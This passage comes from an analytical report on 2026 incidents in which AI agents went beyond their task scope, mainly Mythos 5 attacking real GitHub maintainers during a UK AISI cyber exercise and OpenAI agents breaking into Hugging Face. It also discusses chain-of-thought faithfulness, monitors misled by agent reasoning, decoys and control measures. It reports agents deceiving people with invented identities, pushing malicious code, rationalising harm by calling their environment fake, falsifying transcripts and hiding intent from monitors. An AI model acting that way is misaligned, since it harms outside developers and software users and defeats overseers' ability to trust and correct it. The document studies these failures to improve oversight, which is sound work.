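AISI then investigated the behaviour in simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, so the fault isn't peculiar to Anthropic.

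Simulated tests are hard to interpret when the model recognizes the simulation. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake, so these runs don't show whether they would have held back in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such conduct as important evidence of a failure. The summer's incidents strongly support this recommendation, because three of the four models in them had also said that nobody real was involved, or that anyone real had agreed to take part, and the fourth had said so for most of its run.

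By September, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. By early December, METR did not appear to have published findings on the incidents, and its other recent work on Anthropic can't substitute for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which may be a bad sign for how much the public will learn about the incidents.

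### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary English. Another, the template lens, measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

Both tools found faint signs of doubt. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The other tool detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The autoencoder also described only 103 of the model's 2,430 answers (4%) as building a justification for continuing.

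Even the suggestive descriptions have an innocent reading. A model writing an argument that its environment is simulated is building a justification, whether or not the argument is sincere. Autoencoders can also produce false details. Anthropic considers the results meaningful where the two tools agree, but inconclusive on their own.

Interpretability is already part of routine testing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic scored test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An overseer has the same difficulty with Mythos 5, because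 even a clear internal signal of doubt would not show how the doubt affected the model's behaviour.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its own experience seems to count against this, since the July diagnosis was based on written reasoning and resampling provided the clearest evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

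### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic also ran the incidents through one of the monitors it uses to review transcripts after the fact. The monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted on that basis.

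The research model's incident suggests that monitors shouldn't ignore what agents write. The same monitor caught that incident, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed it if the model hadn't noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. The commands alone looked like an ordinary exercise. Claude Code's monitor, which never sees an agent's reasoning, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

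An overseer can run the monitor twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and compare the results. If a session looks harmless only when the reasoning is included, the agent's explanation needs checking. This takes more resources and raises more false alarms, since many honest agents have good explanations for odd commands.

AI investigators can also be too trusting. In the OpenAI case, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocuous description. The AI model that summarised the transcript for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Another AI model they asked to review the case suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

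### Agents that wrote down what they were doing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly acknowledged in their reasoning what they were doing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one as writing, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". That agent then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A monitor needs little judgement to flag reasoning this explicit.

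This openness is odd, because at least 20% of the agents in the dataset that Wijk and colleagues used expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% by looser criteria. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. The investigators aren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so its models may never have learned to worry about a grader reading them.

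The transcripts from the two companies' incidents were misleading in almost opposite ways. Anthropic's Mythos 5 left an accurate record of its actions but gave a misleading account of why it took them. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote frankly about their reasons while falsifying small parts of the record of their actions. An overseer who decided after Anthropic's incident to read only actions would have relied on the part of the transcript that OpenAI's agents were learning to fake.

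### How faithful are chains of thought?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what drove the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. One hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. For this hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

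Those models are old now, but Anthropic notes that evaluations of Mythos 5 also show it leaving out some of its thinking. The task matters too, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down but probably can't plan a long intrusion that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Some reasoning only justifies an answer that the model could have given without it. Other reasoning is needed to complete the task, so a model that leaves it out or falsifies it is likely to fail.

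In Mythos 5's transcript, the model's account of what it was about to do is far more reliable than its account of why that was acceptable. Its plans for publishing the package had to be accurate to work, and nothing in them depended on whether the internet was simulated. In five places, the model noted that its next step would work either way, although it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them.

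Training can make chains of thought less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one AI model to read another's reasoning for signs of cheating, then penalising the "bad thoughts" during training. The penalty failed to stop most of the cheating, and the model learned to hide its intent. When training rewards successful cheats but penalises admitting to them, a model earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

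OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, but concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts this. The reviewer thought that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the affected models, but tentatively gave a 3% chance that the training had taught them not to mention concerning things, such as a goal of gaining power. Though small, that chance matters because these are the statements an overseer looking for attack preparation most needs to see.

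Training doesn't always make a model's reasoning more biased. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it, and the rate didn't rise as training went on. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks where the right response was to accept failure. On a scale of 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now says leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

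A lower score could mean that the model had learned to hide its excuses. This seems less likely here than in OpenAI's experiment, because the additional tasks rewarded the model for stopping, not for writing acceptable thoughts.

### When reasoning is evidence, and when it is testimony

An agent gains little by writing that it is out of scope or saving a password for later, since this makes it more likely that somebody will stop it. Courts give some weight to admissions against a speaker's own interest for a similar reason. A statement that excuses what the agent wants to do anyway may be true, but the overseer needs independent evidence for it.

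Finding no harmful plan in an agent's reasoning is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose that an agent preparing harm would mention its plan 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints. Finding no plan would then only multiply the odds of harm by about 0.75. If one harmless session in 10,000 contains something that looks like such a plan, finding one multiplies the odds by 2,500, but odds of one to a million would still only rise to one to 400. A stated plan is a good reason to pause the agent and look closer, but it doesn't prove that the agent intends harm, because agents also write about attacks while doing security work or summarising what they have read.

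If developers began penalising agents for what they write in their chains of thought, agents would admit to planning an attack less often, and the absence of an admission would be even weaker evidence that no attack is planned. An overseer therefore needs to know how the model's developer treats chains of thought in training before deciding how far to trust one that contains no admission.

Suppose the agent in the failing build writes, just before trying the password, that the credential file is there for the build to use. The overseer can quickly check the project's instructions, and that may be enough. If they don't mention the file, the overseer can show the file alone to another copy of the model and ask whose passwords these are. The overseer can also rerun the agent against a simulated server, after adding a line to the file saying that only the backup team may use the passwords. If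 the agent then stops or asks for permission, it was probably confused about what it was allowed to use. If it finds a new reason to log in, the overseer should stop relying on its explanations.

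## Does an agent have to mean harm to be preparing it?

Even if the overseer of the failing build establishes that the agent only wanted a working build, the owner of the server it tried to enter may still call the login attempt an attack. The same question arose in a much more serious case in July 2026, when an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software because it thought this would help it finish an exercise.

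### An exercise that reached real people

The UK AISI tests in which Mythos 5 went out of scope compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Staff left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action over the internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

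That agent's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. According to Anthropic's account, as retold in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it first tried permitted approaches, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the range contacted the code-sharing site GitHub, and concluded that malicious code placed there might reach the machine. It chose a project belonging to developers with no connection to the exercise.

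The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented identities to press for approval. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied doing anything wrong. It then submitted another malicious version, claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

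The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. UK AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This monitoring covered the institute's systems in general, and nothing monitored the agents' actions while the exercise ran. Staff soon found the malicious change on GitHub and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

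People outside the institute had already kept the code out. A member of the public opened it in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, and a maintainer refused to approve it. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token budget. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

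An overseer would have had good reason to suspect attack preparation, because the agent sought access that nobody had granted, disguised what its code did, and planted instructions meant to take over other people's AI coding tools. In the same exercise, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Yet UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to solve the range, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

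### Why access helps with almost any goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including resources and their own survival, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal, and such goals converge when many different final goals give an agent a reason to pursue them.

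Access is a clear example. Let *A* be the plans open to an agent now, *B* the extra plans that a password would open up, and *u* a measure of how well a plan serves the agent's goal. Then

best *u* in *A* and *B* together ≥ best *u* in *A* alone

because an agent with the password can still do everything it could do without it. This holds whether *u* measures passing builds, solved exercises or damage done. An agent that repairs software and an agent that sabotages it therefore both have a reason to want the password, and seeing one of them reach for it says little about which it is.

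The inequality shows only that access is useful when getting it has no drawbacks. An agent may still not take it, because getting access takes effort and may lead to a shutdown. It may also treat going out of scope as bad in itself, and then it will pass up access that would have helped. So two agents with the same goal can behave very differently.

Järviniemi and colleagues found such differences when they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified in-scope target. All eight models often investigated parties outside the challenge, but they differed in what they did next.

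| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
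| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. Every model had the same task, so the other rates in the table suggest that attacking an outsider reflects how a model treats limits more than its final goal.

It also shows that the strength of the sign depends on the model. Even if an agent secretly planning harm always tried to deliver malicious code, it would be only about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6) as likely to do so in these scenarios as an ordinary Mythos 5. For Opus 5, the ratio could be as high as 100. Both ratios should be higher in everyday work, as with other tests that tempt agents to overstep.

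Instrumental convergence also applies less strongly to small tasks, so if an agent gets more access than its task needs, or keeps access after the task ends, that is still evidence of another goal, or at least of a bad habit.

### A test for what an agent intends

To say what the agent in the July incident intended, we need a definition that doesn't depend on settling whether an AI model has a mind. Ward and colleagues give one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Simplified, an agent took action *a* in order to bring about outcome *O* if there is some alternative action *b* for which

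value of *b* when *O* is certain to happen anyway ≥ value of *a*

where "value" means how well the result serves the agent's goals on average. A man carries an umbrella in order to stay dry. If he were certain to stay dry anyway, he could just as well leave it at home. The umbrella also drips on the office floor, but a floor that was certain to get wet anyway would give him no reason to leave the umbrella behind. Staying dry is what he intends, and the wet floor is a side effect.

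The table applies this to the agent's invented identities. The answers are inferences from what it did, since they don't come from reruns.

| Suppose this were certain anyway | Would the agent still need the identities? | What the outcome was to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the protected data | No | Its final goal |
| Its code reaches the machine in the range | No | A means |
| The maintainer believes that other users support the change | No | A means |
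| Other people who use the software come to harm | Yes | A side effect |

By this definition, the agent in the third row intended the deception because it needed the maintainer to believe something false, even though it had no interest in deceiving anyone for its own sake. UK AISI instead describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Under this definition, the harm to the software's users was a by-product, since the agent would have gained nothing from it.

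So an agent can prepare an attack without meaning harm. It has to be trying to secure the means for an action, and that action has to be harmful, but harm needn't be the agent's goal. This makes one distinction among the five explanations for the failing build less clear. An agent that pursues its task by forbidden means usually isn't preparing an attack, but it is if those means include attacking somebody.

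An overseer can apply the definition by running an experiment. In the failing build, the agent may have sought the password to fetch a missing component. The overseer can put that component in the project's folder and rerun the agent from the start. If the agent repairs the build and never touches the password file, it probably opened the file the first time to fix the build. If it still tries the password, it sought the login for something else. OpenAI's agents accidentally underwent a version of this experiment when they kept attacking after obtaining their test's answers.

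A pass in this experiment is weaker evidence than a failure. An agent with a second purpose might recognise the test, or leave the password alone because it expects a better chance later.

### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

What an agent intends depends on what it believes about its situation. If the agent took the maintainer for a scripted character, it intended to deceive a character and did not foresee harm to real people, even as a side effect. In August, UK AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews quotes the agent as writing in its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent apparently kept treating the developers as part of the exercise.

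By October there was better evidence. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

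A model that stopped one time in nine would produce 25 attacks in a row only about 5% of the time. So by that point in the run, whatever the agent believed about the maintainer restrained it very little.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the belief mattered more at the beginning. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. From the middle of the attack onwards, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

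When Mythos 5 argued invalidly that the maintainer was simulated, it most often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such a file. It also argued circularly that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never send an agent after one. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Like Anthropic, they suspect biased reasoning, but they don't have the information about the model's training needed to confirm it.

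The uncertainty about whether the agent thought the maintainer was a person or a character matters much more for judging how reckless it was than for judging what it was trying to do. In either case, it wanted the code accepted so that it could reach the protected data.

### The case for setting purpose aside

The maintainer has little reason to care why the agent acted. If the change had gone through, the malicious code would have been in the project whether the agent wanted to pass an exercise or to take revenge on programmers. On this view, an overseer should judge an agent by the boundary it crossed and the harm it made possible.

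One argument for this view is that stopping an agent can take much less time than understanding its motives. UK AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert and published its analysis of the agent's motives 87 days later. Another is that a barrier works whatever the agent's purpose. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls protections around such tests essential because they have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A third argument comes from instrumental convergence. If almost any goal can lead an agent to seek access, overseers who wait for signs of a hostile goal will still be waiting in most of the dangerous cases.

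The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, graded the summer's incidents largely in this way. Its method, borrowed from warning analysis, uses a list of worrying behaviours and a scale on which Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents at Level 2. IST found that the agents seemed to be pursuing their tasks and no broader goal, but it still called the UK AISI case the most concerning. IST does take some account of purpose, because its list includes both unauthorised access, which an overseer can find in a log, and "scheming", which is a judgement about what the agent was trying to do.

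Some people set the agent's purpose aside because they think humans are responsible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the decisions that people made. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of monitoring, and that people have to answer for the agents they create and give tasks to.

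Mitchell's description fits the attacks on the simulated network better than the attack on the maintainer, because UK AISI asked for hacking but not for invented identities or an attack on a stranger. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the agents' behavior either, because in some runs agents went beyond the exercise even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

Judging an agent by the boundary it crossed and by the harm it made possible can also lead to different conclusions. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 the faulty instructions in ten runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of them the model tried to attack the route it had been told to leave alone. These attempts endangered nobody, because the route was part of the simulation and was the one the designers had meant the model to use. An overseer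 who judges by harm can ignore them, but one who judges by boundaries has to count them as violations. The second overseer will probably say they matter because a model willing to break this rule may break others, which is already an argument about how the model makes its choices.

### The case for finding out why

People who think an agent's purpose matters can accept that the agent had to be stopped whatever it wanted. They are concerned about what it will do next time.

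An over-eager agent will probably overstep less if overseers make sure its task is solvable and let it give up without penalty. Fixing the task won't remove hidden aims, and an agent with hidden aims may behave perfectly in tests, so overseers would have to revoke its access and stop relying on its work.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in the simulated challenges, meaning neither delivered malicious code to an outsider. An overseer who judged only by effects would rate them equally safe, but their reasons for holding back differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An easier target would remove those obstacles but not Opus 5.5's objections. The scores of OpenAI's later models are consistent with this, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7% and GPT-6 Astra at 32%, although Järviniemi and colleagues offer greater capability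 only as a partial explanation.

Developers already treat different kinds of misalignment differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses misalignment the company knows of, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and unknown misalignment that is pervasive. It considers catastrophic harm from the first two kinds likely to be mitigated, but harm from the third only "somewhat likely" to be.

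The weak point of this view is the quality of the evidence. Newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' experiments, but XenoSpectrum reports that the organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its challenge was a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. An improvement that came from training should carry over to real work, but one that came from suspecting a test may not.

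An over-eager agent can still be harmful or hard to correct. Mythos 5 was apparently over-eager, and it rarely stopped once its attack was under way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the tendency may be hard to remove because it has appeared at several companies with strong commercial reasons to get rid of it. Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to any single cause in its training, and finding a cause wouldn't guarantee a fix.

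### Where the disagreement changes a decision

Part of the dispute is about what "rogue" means. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says that OpenAI's agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what it was asked, though it cheated. Hobbhahn replies that "rogue" fits if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither thinks the agent had developed malicious goals.

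In practice, different decisions need different information.

| Decision | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to block an action or end a run | The boundary crossed |
| Whom to warn, and how urgently | The harm made possible |
| How much network access a test should have | The harm made possible |
| Whether to repair the task, retrain the model or withdraw it | Why the agent acted |
| Whether to trust the same model with other work | Why the agent acted |
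| Whether to let the model monitor other agents | Why the agent acted |

The two sides would do much the same on the day of an incident, but they would disagree about resuming afterwards. If only effects matter, UK AISI can resume testing Mythos 5 once the network is secure, and Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Securing the network works well for a test range. It helps much less when a company's coding agent has to use GitHub every day, because the company can't close off the place where the harm would happen. The company has to rely partly on the agent's own restraint, so it needs to know why the agent held back before.

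They also disagree about how much an investigation is worth. It can take reruns, outside reviewers and months of staff time, and those resources could instead go into better barriers, which would protect against agents of every kind. For a single test range, barriers are probably the better use of those resources. But when thousands of companies use a model with different barriers, or none, only its developer can correct the tendency everywhere at once, and the developer needs some idea of the cause to choose the correction.

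If overseers mistook an agent with hidden aims for an over-eager one, they would give it back its access. They can therefore accept the over-eager explanation on modest evidence when deciding how to repair a task, but should want considerably more before using it as a reason to restore an agent's access.

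## What should overseers do while they are still unsure?

The overseer of the failing build has blocked the login but still doesn't know why the agent tried it. A full investigation can take weeks, as Anthropic's did, and the developer wants a working build this afternoon. In the meantime, the overseer can make the agent's next steps easier to interpret and limit the damage in case the worst explanation is correct.

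### Stating the limits

Telling an agent what it may not do takes almost no effort, and it makes a violation much stronger evidence that the agent is preparing harm. Suppose nobody has mentioned the other machines on the network, and 10% of harmless agents probe them, as do 50% of agents preparing harm. A probe then has a likelihood ratio of 5. An explicit prohibition would lower the rate among harmless agents, because few of them would misunderstand it. If that rate falls to 0.1% and the rate among agents preparing harm stays at 50%, the ratio rises to 500.

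A hostile agent may also obey the prohibition to avoid attention. If only 5% of the agents preparing harm still probe the machines, the ratio is 50. Each probe is still better evidence than it was without the prohibition, but the overseer will see fewer probes.

These rates are invented, but OpenAI measured a drop of about that size after the Hugging Face break-in. It tested how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the agents ran in OpenAI's customer software with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request. That prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, while research models had been getting a lighter, more generic one. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, it doesn't show how much of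 the drop came from stating the limits. Qu and colleagues' paired tasks isolate that effect better because they differ only in whether the limits are stated.

The wording of an agent's limits also matters. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". All four prompts in its own incidents falsely claimed that the agent had no internet access. An agent that finds such a claim to be false may conclude that the internet it has reached is simulated. An instruction still applies even if someone has left a connection open, so breaking it is harder to excuse.

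UK AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, explaining that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Stating the limits once at the start of a long session may not be enough, because Mythos 5 often ignored a scope reminder within three steps of reading it. Overseers can repeat the limits just before the steps where they matter.

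Explicit limits also give a monitor something definite to check, although they do little to expose preparation that stays within them. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alert when an agent contacts an unlisted machine, makes destructive changes outside its workspace or changes its own privileges. In a test with harmful instructions planted in files that a coding agent reads, the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs, and the monitor raised no alert in the other seven. In every harmful run the monitor missed, the agent had added to the project's settings an outside address where it could later have sent the code, but it never sent anything. An overseer looking for attack preparation most wants to see this kind of step, where the agent sets something up but does not use it.

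### Decoys

A decoy has no legitimate use, so when an agent uses one, the overseer knows that the agent has crossed a boundary and can rule out the explanation that the task required the decoy. The other four explanations remain. A confused agent may take the decoy for a test password, an agent cutting corners may hope it opens something useful, and a hijacked agent may be following orders to collect whatever it finds.

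The best recent measurements come from a small laboratory study, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026). Ghifiardi built an imitation records service with a deliberate flaw, a page that leaked a working key, and told AI agents to get the protected records out. In the first study, two sessions also had decoys elsewhere on the service. The agent touched none of them, since it had already found the real key and needed only six requests to finish.

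Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, 20 in each of three conditions.

| What the flawed page held | Sessions in which the agent got the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the real key. The decoy only identified the agent, which it did in nearly every session because it was where the agent was already looking.

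In a further study, Ghifiardi also gave some agents legitimate work on the same service. One had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy it found instead and was cut off. Another saw the decoy and left it alone. Two agents are too few to establish a rate, but the premise that innocent users never touch a decoy comes from experience with people, so an overseer has to measure how often harmless agents use decoys before treating a hit as strong evidence. The models in these experiments were also very small by current standards, and stronger ones may be more or less likely to use a decoy.

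The chance of a hit depends on how many real credentials surround the decoys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a simple formula for an agent that picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys:

chance of picking a decoy = *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

Suppose the overseer adds four decoys to the twelve passwords in the failing build's file. An agent that tries one password at random has a 25% chance of hitting a decoy, and an agent that tries four different ones has a 73% chance. An agent that reads the labels and tries only the entry for the build server never hits one. So the decoys would mostly catch agents that try credentials indiscriminately, and surplus access is one of the signs of preparation. These percentages no longer hold if an agent can tell the real credentials from the decoys.

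Decoys can also keep an attacker busy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system called AgentSnare that lured attacking agents into a decoy machine. No agent achieved a real break-in in three attempts at each of 15 test tasks. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research network, but it hasn't published how often its agents touch them.

### Repairing the task, and asking another model

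An agent that probes because its task is broken should stop once the task works. The overseer can test this by rerunning the failing build with the missing component in place, or by pausing the live session, putting the component in the folder and letting the agent continue. The second test is quicker but less conclusive. Anthropic's models tended to continue whatever they were already doing, so an agent might keep probing after the reason for it has gone. A rerun from the start avoids this problem.

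Even if an agent keeps probing in a rerun, that doesn't prove it has a hidden purpose. Some of UK AISI's agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. They seem to have been over-eager, but a repair test would have made them look as if they had a hidden purpose.

Offering the agent a way out is a similar test, and its result also depends on timing. Anthropic's research model always took the offer soon after discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic tested the same offer from a later point, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Overseers will learn most from the offer if they include it in the original instructions.

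The overseer can also show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model. In Anthropic's incidents, fresh copies recognised signs of a real system far more often than the agent had, but they saw each piece of evidence on its own. A copy that reads the agent's whole transcript may adopt the agent's view. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about its own whole transcript, the model admitted only about 23% of the time that the reasoning was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it nearly every time when given the same transcript.

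This suggests using a different model, or removing the agent's commentary first. The newer models' answers still call for some caution, because they admitted bias at nearly the same rate for every transcript, as would a model that tends to agree with pointed questions. Their answers about whether the systems were real varied more between transcripts. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that they were real about 65% of the time for Mythos 5's transcript and 79% for the research model's. For the failing build, "Whose passwords are these?" is therefore a better question than "Was the agent biased?"

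### What if the agent suspects a test?

An agent preparing harm might behave well only because it suspects that a password is a decoy or that the overseer has staged the repair. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions told it what to look for, and in 19% otherwise.

This objection weakens the evidence from a passed decoy test, but a failed test is still informative. Suppose 20% of agents preparing harm use a decoy, because the rest are suspicious, and 0.1% of harmless agents do. Using the decoy then multiplies the odds that an agent is preparing harm by 200, while not using it multiplies them by about 0.8. Overseers can therefore worry more about an agent that uses a decoy, but they shouldn't relax just because an agent hasn't used one.

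Suspicion can also protect the system, because an agent that thinks any stray password might be planted has a reason to leave the real ones alone too. Some of the measures above don't look like tests, since a clear scope, a working task and permission to give up are part of assigning work properly.

Agents don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. If an agent writes that a password is obviously part of a test and then uses it, the overseer has learned how it behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake, and still has to find out how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real.

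Some researchers design oversight on the assumption that the agent may be hostile, so that safety doesn't depend on working out its purpose. In ordinary work, overseers mostly have to choose how far to restrict an agent that is probably harmless.

| Response | Cost if the agent is harmless | What a harmful agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log its actions and watch | Computing power and staff time | Everything it could do before |
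| Review risky actions before they run | Delays and some refused work | Anything the reviewer takes for part of the task |
| Narrow its access | Parts of the task may fail | Use the access it has left |
| Pause it | The task loses time | Nothing new itself, but other copies can continue |
| Stop all similar runs | Many tasks lose time | Benefit from anything it set up earlier |

### Logging and review

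Logging interferes least with the agent, but it takes computing power. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. For models in its stronger Astra class, the requirement covers all internal use with tools. Before July, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the break-in began.

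Records help an overseer reconstruct what an agent did, but to stop an action, a person or a system has to review it before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, the monitor described earlier. Anthropic ran the classifier on the transcripts of three of its incidents, then reran the models from some of the points where the classifier refused an action.

| Model | Share of actions the classifier would have blocked | What the model did after a refusal |
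|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, which the classifier blocked again |
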